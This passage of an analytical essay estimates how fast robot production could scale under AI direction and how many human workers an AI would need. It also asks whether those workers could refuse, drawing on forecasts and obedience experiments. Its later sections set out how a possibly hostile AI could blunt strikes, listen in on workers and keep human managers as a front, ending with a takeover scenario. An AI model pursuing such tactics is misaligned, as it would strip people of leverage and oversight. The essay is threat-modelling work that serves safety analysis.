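$$\frac{90\text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 840\text{ million robots a year.}$$

He rounded this to a billion and thought industry might reach it in under five years. Without the car plants, he expected the growth to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year. He guessed that superintelligent management could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

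In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that if people alone directed a wartime effort to build humanoids, production might grow tenfold each year and reach a billion a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, he expected reaching that level to take about one year. But by his account, American production of combat aircraft grew roughly tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then only doubled each year. If robot production grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled annually, it would take about 12 years to go from 10,000 a year to a billion.

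*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a slower increase than his reply to Todd does. Governments waive regulations in special economic zones, where displaced workers come for high pay and build factories under the AI's instructions. By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence arrives in the story, the zones produce a million robots a month. To support a doubling time of about a year, *AI 2027* notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

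Weight is a crude measure for this purpose. A car factory receives engines, seats and electronics from suppliers, whose own factories, mines and steel mills would have to grow too. A kilogram of robot also contains more motors, joints and sensors than a kilogram of car. A reader of Todd's article argued that factories usually run short of parts before they run out of floor space, and that complex precision machines still need much assembly by hand. The reader guessed that robots would take about 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

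### What robot makers would run short of

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) was written for Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. It examines factories and parts in more detail, starting with current production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
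| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is hard to extrapolate, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. As production expanded, precision reducers would probably run short first. These are the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If humanoid makers used the world's entire output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 robots a year.

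Making the billion robots a year that Shulman and Todd calculated would require 2,000 times the current production of reducers, or eleven doublings. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Manufacturers could also redesign robots to use fewer reducers.

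Converting the factories themselves looks more feasible. An American car plant can change over completely in 6 to 10 months, and China can build a comparable new factory in 6 to 9. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 would run them. Willow Run alone employed about 40,000 people at its peak.

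This workforce is small enough that ordinary hiring could supply it. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and people could train while the plants are being built, so AI direction would save little time in final assembly. It could help more among suppliers, whose workers the estimate leaves out. A reducer company trying to grow 30-fold would need many people to set up and run its machines. An AI might train them quickly, but the company would still have to buy the machines.

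If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and say that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* describes production reaching 12 million robots a year in about a third of that time, but doesn't specify how many are humanoids. The estimates are not directly comparable because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they exclude the effect of robots helping to build other robots. Superintelligent management would have to account for roughly the difference between the estimates, and nobody has direct evidence of how much it would contribute.

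### How quickly robots could build more robots

Once robots can do all the work of building robots, their number can grow without more people. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways how long that number would take to double. They first compared the value American manufacturing adds each year, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings it uses. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value. (The Forethought note gives these figures as billions instead of trillions, which doesn't change the ratio.) Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

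The other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A human manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn back its price in five months.

A short payback time does not mean that the number of robots can double that fast. The price of a robot normally includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the owner expects to use the factory for years. Shulman told Patel that if everything has to double within a year, a factory that would normally serve for ten years has to earn most of its cost in the first, which makes capital about ten times as expensive. He said that cheaper designs and not having to pay human wages could offset this, leaving a doubling time of less than a year at first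 and months later. After a similar correction, Forethought's note estimates a doubling time of about a year, although it later gives "a few years, rather than months or decades".

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also accounted for suppliers. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. He combined US government statistics on what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminum, with data on each industry's equipment. He then used a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. He assumed that robots and computers replace all human labor but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

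If the economy grows continuously at a rate $\gamma$ per year, its doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}.$$

Binder's detailed model gives a $\gamma$ of 0.56 when factories keep their present hours, which means a doubling time of about 15 months. Running them around the clock raises $\gamma$ to 0.79 and shortens the doubling time to about 11 months. The cost of the robots has surprisingly little effect on these times. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out the method, finds that the economy would still double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected.

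In this model, a $30,000 robot that replaces workers paid $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy that makes the robot still takes about a year to double, because it also has to add power stations, mines, metalworks and buildings.

The estimates that put the doubling time at about a year are closely related versions of one argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Davidson commented on a draft of Binder's work. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's treatment, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they basically agree with. Binder's version has much better data than the others.

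Industry averages can also hide a shortage of one particular part. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argued that advanced chips might be the main limit, because they are so complex to make and new capacity takes so long to build. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs and that building more capacity can make up for long delays, though it was possible that a larger category in the data hid the problem. The data could hide a shortage of reducers in the same way.

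### Why the first doubling takes longer

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metalworks and construction, whereas today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long the shift to such an industrial economy would take if people kept their present standard of living. It measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything else needs energy and power stations are slow to build.

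| Years until utilities grow to | Present working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times assume that new equipment works as soon as someone pays for it. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years even when everything runs around the clock, and four to five if people also consume some of the growth. All of these estimates count from the point when robots can do every job and investors have begun to redirect the economy. Companies would probably have started moving toward automation before then, which would shorten the change.

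In the same model, the stock of robots grows much faster than the supply of energy, to more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Converting existing factories and buildings barely helps the economy as a whole and shortens the first doubling of utilities by a few months at most, because most existing equipment makes things people still need and much of the rest of the country's wealth is in housing. A converted car plant could therefore speed up production of the first robots but do little to speed up the supply of energy and materials for later ones.

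A shortage of the machines that make other machines would hold back robot production in the early years. Binder notes that machine tools would be in short supply, as they were during the Second World War, and that investors would bid up their price. A novice with perfect coaching would still need a lathe, and extra workers could only keep each lathe running for more hours. If a factory now runs 40 hours a week, staffing it for all 168 would raise its output to at most 4.2 times its current level, unless AI also found ways to make the machines work faster.

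In Binder's model, robots do all the work from the start, so it has no AI-directed human workers. But the difference between its two columns suggests where such workers might help. Running equipment around the clock brings the first doubling forward by almost two years, before accounting for construction delays, and people could work the night shifts if robots were scarce. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Workers might also help with construction, since some of it needs labor more than machines.

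### A toy model of the time saved

None of these estimates isolates how much sooner robots would arrive because an AI was directing the workers. A very simple model can do so. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the sources. Suppose the number of robots $N$ grows as

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = q\,(gL + rN).$$

Here $L$ is the number of people building robots, including those who make the parts, and $q$ is the number of robots that one ordinary worker adds in a year. Each finished robot does the work of $r$ such workers. AI direction multiplies what people produce by $g$, so $g = 1$ means no guidance. If there are no robots at the start, the solution is

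$$N(t) = \frac{gL}{r}\left(e^{qrt} - 1\right).$$

Once robots do most of the building, their number doubles every $T = \ln 2/(qr)$ years. The time needed to reach a target of $N^*$ robots is

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{rN^*}{gL}\right).$$

Guidance that gives a $g$-fold gain saves at most $\log_2 g$ doubling times, however many robots the AI wants. This is because dividing by $g$ inside a logarithm subtracts $\log_2 g$, and the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters when the target is large. If the doubling time is one year, a tenfold gain saves up to about 3.3 years and a twofold gain saves up to one year.

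The table assumes 10 million workers, robots that each do the work of three people because they never stop, and a doubling time of one year.

| Robots wanted | No guidance | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |
| 100 million | 5.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 billion | 8.2 years | 7.2 years | 5.0 years |

A tenfold gain from AI guidance removes most of the wait for the first 10 million robots but shortens the wait for a billion by only 40 percent, because robots eventually far outnumber people and guiding the people then adds little. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds a similar pattern for investment. In its own simple model, cutting the share of national output invested in the robot economy from 13 percent to 0.1 percent, a 130-fold reduction, delays the first doubling from about five years to about twelve.

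The time saved grows with the doubling time. A tenfold gain would save almost ten years if robots took three years to double in number, and about 20 months if they took six months. AI-directed labor is therefore most valuable to an AI whose robots take longest to double. In the extreme case, robots are useful as products but cannot yet build other robots, so $r$ is zero and the number built is $qgLt$. Guidance then divides the time needed to build a given number of robots by $g$.

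In the equation, $g$ and $L$ always appear multiplied together, so a tenfold gain from coaching has the same effect as ten times as many workers without it. A government or company that could recruit enough people would get the same saving from ordinary training, so the advantage of AI direction would be that it needs fewer people.

The model is too optimistic about how fast production starts. With the numbers in the table, 10 million unguided workers build robots at a rate of 2.3 million a year from the first day, more than 140 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. With a tenfold gain from guidance, they build 23 million a year. That is possible only if the factories, machine tools and reducers are already there. If machines limited the gain to 4.2 times, the most that running them around the clock could add, guidance would save at most about two years.

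The estimate also leaves out the time needed to set up the guidance. If recruiting and equipping the workers delayed the build-up by a year, a twofold gain would save nothing. Robots wear out, which slows growth, while better designs speed it up. In its note, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Guidance would still save time mainly in the first few doublings, which would make up a larger share of the total wait if growth sped up this way.

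The equation treats robot and human labor as interchangeable, which is its most important limitation for estimating how long AI would depend on human workers. If robots could do everything except one essential job, their number could grow as predicted while the AI still needed people for that job.

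## How many people would still be needed, and whether they could refuse

An AI may still need people for jobs that robots cannot do, but how much this protects them depends on who can do those jobs. The AI might need experts, because they know things it does not. It might need only physical labor, which anyone willing to follow instructions could provide. Or it might need nobody, which is what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. AI-directed labor could end the need for experts years before robots can replace manual workers.

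Shulman gave the example of chip factories in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He said that expanding the workforce is one of the biggest obstacles to the industry's rapid growth, because there are plenty of people but too few with the necessary skills and training. If AI had the skills of the best engineers, ordinary people could do the physical work under its direction until there were enough robots. This assumes that the AI has learned the factories' unwritten know-how, which Lee doubts, and that newcomers can make the necessary movements.

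### A thousand people or tens of millions

In a discussion with Lee, Cotra asked about a milestone short of self-sufficiency, in which an AI no longer needs experts and instead directs a thousand people without special skills, who wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work. Lee agreed that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but he thought the AI would need tens of millions of people.

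Cotra explained that the thousand people would work alongside millions of robots, doing odd jobs as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still thought a thousand was far too few, because small tasks that need a person are scattered across the economy. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine, even if machines do 99 percent of the work. He later said he did not know whether the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

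Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what kind of machine will do the work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots. She compares physical work to office work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately. Later, models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor or self-driving trucks, because they are cheaper and easier to repair. Each machine would do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and a person would carry parts to it, unload it or fix it.

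The number of people needed depends partly on whether the robots are general-purpose. A general-purpose robot could do whatever odd job came up at its site, while a specialized machine would need a person nearby to do it. The table shows how much difference this makes in an invented economy of 20 million workers spread evenly over 200,000 sites. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 4.2 people, each working 40 hours a week.

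| Share of work automated | People needed if they could work anywhere | People needed if every site must always have someone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 840,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 840,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 | 840,000 |

In the last column, automating more than 99 percent of the work doesn't reduce the number of people any further. The actual number would lie between the two columns, since many faults can wait for a repair crew. If one crew could cover 20 sites, 42,000 people would be enough to keep someone on call at all times. Getting down to a thousand people would require robots that could handle nearly every surprise on their own.

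Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She wants someone to map the whole process, from mines and power stations to finished chips, and track how that number falls. Until someone does, her figure of a thousand and Lee's figure of tens of millions are both guesses about a hypothetical economy.

Their forecasts also imply very different lengths for the period in which AI needs people for manual work but few experts. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, which would make this period short. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median forecast is 50 years. If he is right and AI soon learns to direct novices, it could depend on them for decades.

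Lee said a rapid increase in humanoid robots would be evidence against his view, even if the robots were not very good. Most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, so widespread use in ordinary jobs would be a better test.

### What the hands would do

Binder also broke down the labor in his self-expanding industrial economy, where restaurants, schools and most other services nearly disappear. He used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to divide the remaining jobs into tasks, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

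| What the task requires | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| No body, or the task is no longer needed | Just over half |
| Operating a vehicle, crane or other machine | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

An AI in a data center could do the tasks that don't require a body, which are mostly paperwork, coordination and routine data collection. It could take over the machines by adding sensors and controls, and do most of the inspection with fixed instruments or cheap drones. About half of the manual work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is installation, maintenance and repair.

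These shares suggest a smaller maximum gain from AI direction than if hand motions made up about 10 percent of all work, as Shulman guesses. If manual tasks take a third of workers' time and AI does everything else, the same people can produce at most three times as much, unless they also get faster at the manual tasks. Until companies install the extra sensors and controls, people might also have to drive the machines and read the instruments, which would reduce the limit to just over twice as much.

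Binder thinks existing types of robot could do most of the manual work if a capable AI controlled them. He guesses that a few percent of the tasks still could not be automated today, and that the hardest are those people do by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel, and those that involve floppy materials, such as routing a bundle of wires. For construction, he did not go through the tasks one by one.

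A novice with an earpiece might be able to do many of the tasks that are hardest for robots. An ordinary person can feel whether a plug has gone into its socket, and the AI could tell them which plug goes where. Other tasks, such as repairing worn machinery in a cramped space, might require both sensitive hands and years of practice.

Redesign could also remove some of Lee's scattered jobs. Companies can build whole power rooms in a factory and deliver them as finished units. A robot can pull out a failed part and send it to a workshop, so nobody has to repair it in place. Redesign is much easier in a new plant than on old telephone poles or in old crawl spaces, so people might remain essential longest at sites with the oldest equipment.

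### Fewer people per product, but not fewer people

Automation can greatly reduce the labor in each product without reducing the number of workers. If $\ell$ is the amount of human labor in each unit and $Q$ is the number of units produced, the workforce is

$$L = \ell Q.$$

Binder points out that if automation cut the labor needed for a given amount of construction to a tenth of today's level, the existing workforce could support ten times as much construction without new hiring. If output doubled every year, it would take about 3.3 years to grow that much. After that, the industry would have to automate more of the work or hire more people.

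An AI economy could therefore look almost fully automated while employing as many people as ever. But an AI may employ many more people during rapid growth than it needs to keep running. If a strike stopped construction, the existing data centers could stay in operation as long as people or robots maintained the power supply and replaced failed parts. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is harder to reach, because it also requires growth.

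Binder's industrial economy also leaves out most of what human workers consume. An AI that needed a million people would have to make sure they had food, homes and medical care. Robots might provide much of this, but the AI would need more people for anything robots couldn't provide.

### What a strike could achieve

Workers can pressure an employer by refusing to work if replacing them takes a long time. A strike in a job that takes two years to learn could stop the work for two years unless the employer finds other trained people. If an AI can guide newcomers through the job on their first day, the strike stops the work only until they arrive. AI direction would therefore weaken strikes even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

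Skilled workers can also lose a strike. In August 1981, the US government fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. It won because it could keep most flights going with supervisors, military staff and controllers who had not joined the strike, and because it accepted fewer flights while it rebuilt the workforce, which took years. An AI that could train or guide replacements would create a similar reserve of workers in many other occupations.

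Automation also lets each remaining worker stop more production by refusing to work. If machines do 99 percent of the work at a plant and one person does the rest, that person's absence can idle machinery that does the work of 99 people. An employer would pay a lot to end such a stoppage quickly, but doesn't need to if someone else will do the job for ordinary pay. The worker's leverage therefore depends on how soon a replacement can arrive.

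That could take a while at some of the places Lee describes. A lone worker at a remote mine may be hard to replace for several days, and a chip factory could eventually run out of material if it had no other source. But an AI could prepare by storing materials, training several people for each essential post, and sending the first reliable robots to the places where a refusal would do the most harm. Workers would have the most leverage where equipment fails unpredictably and spare parts or replacement workers are far away.

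Scattered workers would also find it harder to organize than workers in one factory. An AI that listened to them all day might hear about a strike before it began. Gig drivers have coordinated protests, but their apps could not listen to every conversation they had at work.

Refusal could also become more disruptive for the public. Experts can keep a plant running without its AI, though less efficiently, but novices who have always followed instructions from an earpiece might have to shut it down. If electricity and water depended on plants run by novices, a society that distrusted its AI would have to retrain people before it could safely stop using it. Keeping some experts in practice would make refusal more realistic, even if employers no longer needed them for everyday work.

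### Whether people obey a machine

Leverage matters only if people are willing to refuse. Psychologists have tested that willingness on a small scale by having a human or a machine tell people to do things they would rather not do. The table gives the share who obeyed to the end.

| What people had to do | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Rename computer files for up to 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
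| Another tedious task | 75% | 63% |
| Press ten buttons that seemed to give someone electric shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Do 18 stressful or embarrassing things | About 45% | About 45% |

In the file experiment, at the University of Manitoba, people changed file names in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000, without knowing how many batches there would be. Whenever they wanted to stop, the experimenter, either a person in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot called Nao, urged them to continue. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* points out that Nao looks and sounds very unthreatening, so a more imposing machine might have done better. But later Manitoba tests with a disc-shaped robot and a talking computer server gave similar results, at 38 and 50 percent.

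*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between obedience to a humanoid robot and to a human supervisor, as the second row shows. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, which would matter to an employer even if nobody openly refused.

In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock to another person. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a shorter version in which either a robot or a professor gave the orders. Each group had 20 people, and 18 in each pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The shocks were fake. With groups this small,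 the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference between the robot and the professor, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

The setup for the embarrassing tasks, which included galloping like a horse, is the closest to instruction through an earpiece. People took orders from either a virtual character or a human instructor over video chat, so neither was in the room. The two were equally successful, which suggests that part of a human supervisor's advantage elsewhere may come from being physically present. Neither an AI speaking through a headset nor a remote human boss would have that advantage.

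Machines have done worse than humans at keeping people at a task. In another experiment, a coach urged people to keep looking for targets in blurry radar images after they had asked to stop. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets, who are used to a chain of command, continued for about 28 minutes with a human and between 8 and 11 with various robots.

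Whether people obey an AI could depend as much on how it gives orders as on what it is. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarizes later work on Milgram-type experiments, in which people became less likely to comply as the experimenter's prompts became more forceful. The voltage in Milgram's experiments also rose in small steps, which may have made it harder for people to find a point at which to refuse. Task guidance consists of small steps too, so a polite AI that asks for one reasonable action at a time might meet less resistance than one that issues threats.

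### Orders that people think are wrong

People seem to follow an AI's unethical orders somewhat less than a human's. In an online experiment, 491 people imagined that they worked in personnel and had to recommend a pay cut for a single parent. After they had suggested an amount, a supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151 because single parents miss more work. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the order:

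$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{first choice}}{\text{order} - \text{first choice}}.$$

Average adherence was 0.31 for a human supervisor and 0.24 for an AI. Someone who first suggested $1,000 would end up at about $1,977 with the human and $1,756 with the AI. In another version, where participants believed they were setting another person's bonus, the averages were 0.40 and 0.29. Most people therefore resisted much of the order whoever gave it, and the AI's influence was weaker than the human's but far from zero.

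This may have little to do with people's consciences. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* that people are also less likely to follow an AI than a human when the advice is to behave well. They attribute this to people worrying less about what an AI thinks of them. Workers would have a more practical reason to worry if the AI controlled pay and dismissals.

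Giving a robot formal authority does not always make people more likely to comply with it, though. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews research on compliance with robots and describes the findings on authority as mixed. In one experiment, people working with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. Other research found that people were less likely to comply when a robot punished them, and that they may not accept its right to do so.

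Workers who take instructions from an AI in an ordinary job can also regard their employer as the real authority. IEEE Spectrum reports that people in the laboratory may similarly attribute a robot's authority to a person. An AI could benefit from this by keeping human managers in place, at least in appearance, because workers might then obey it for the same reasons they obey any employer.

We can't tell from these experiments how people would respond to an AI they knew to be hostile. Participants could reasonably assume that a university would not let them be seriously harmed, and they risked little by walking out. They also had to obey for an hour or two at most, while an AI might need its workers for years. Real jobs last longer and pay people to stay. Gig workers already accept many orders from software, though they resist some.

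Lee imagined a society in which one AI model made all the important decisions and told a group of people exactly what to do. He did not think people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't. But even if nearly everyone refused, an AI might find enough workers. If it needed 40 million, one in 200 of the world's roughly 8 billion people would have to agree, and if it needed a thousand, one in 8 million would.

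Finding 40 million willing people in the right places would still be difficult, especially if governments tried to stop them, but finding a thousand would be easier. Cotra warned that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to help it take over. Everyone else would then have to stop those people from working for the AI, because refusing to work for it themselves would make no difference.
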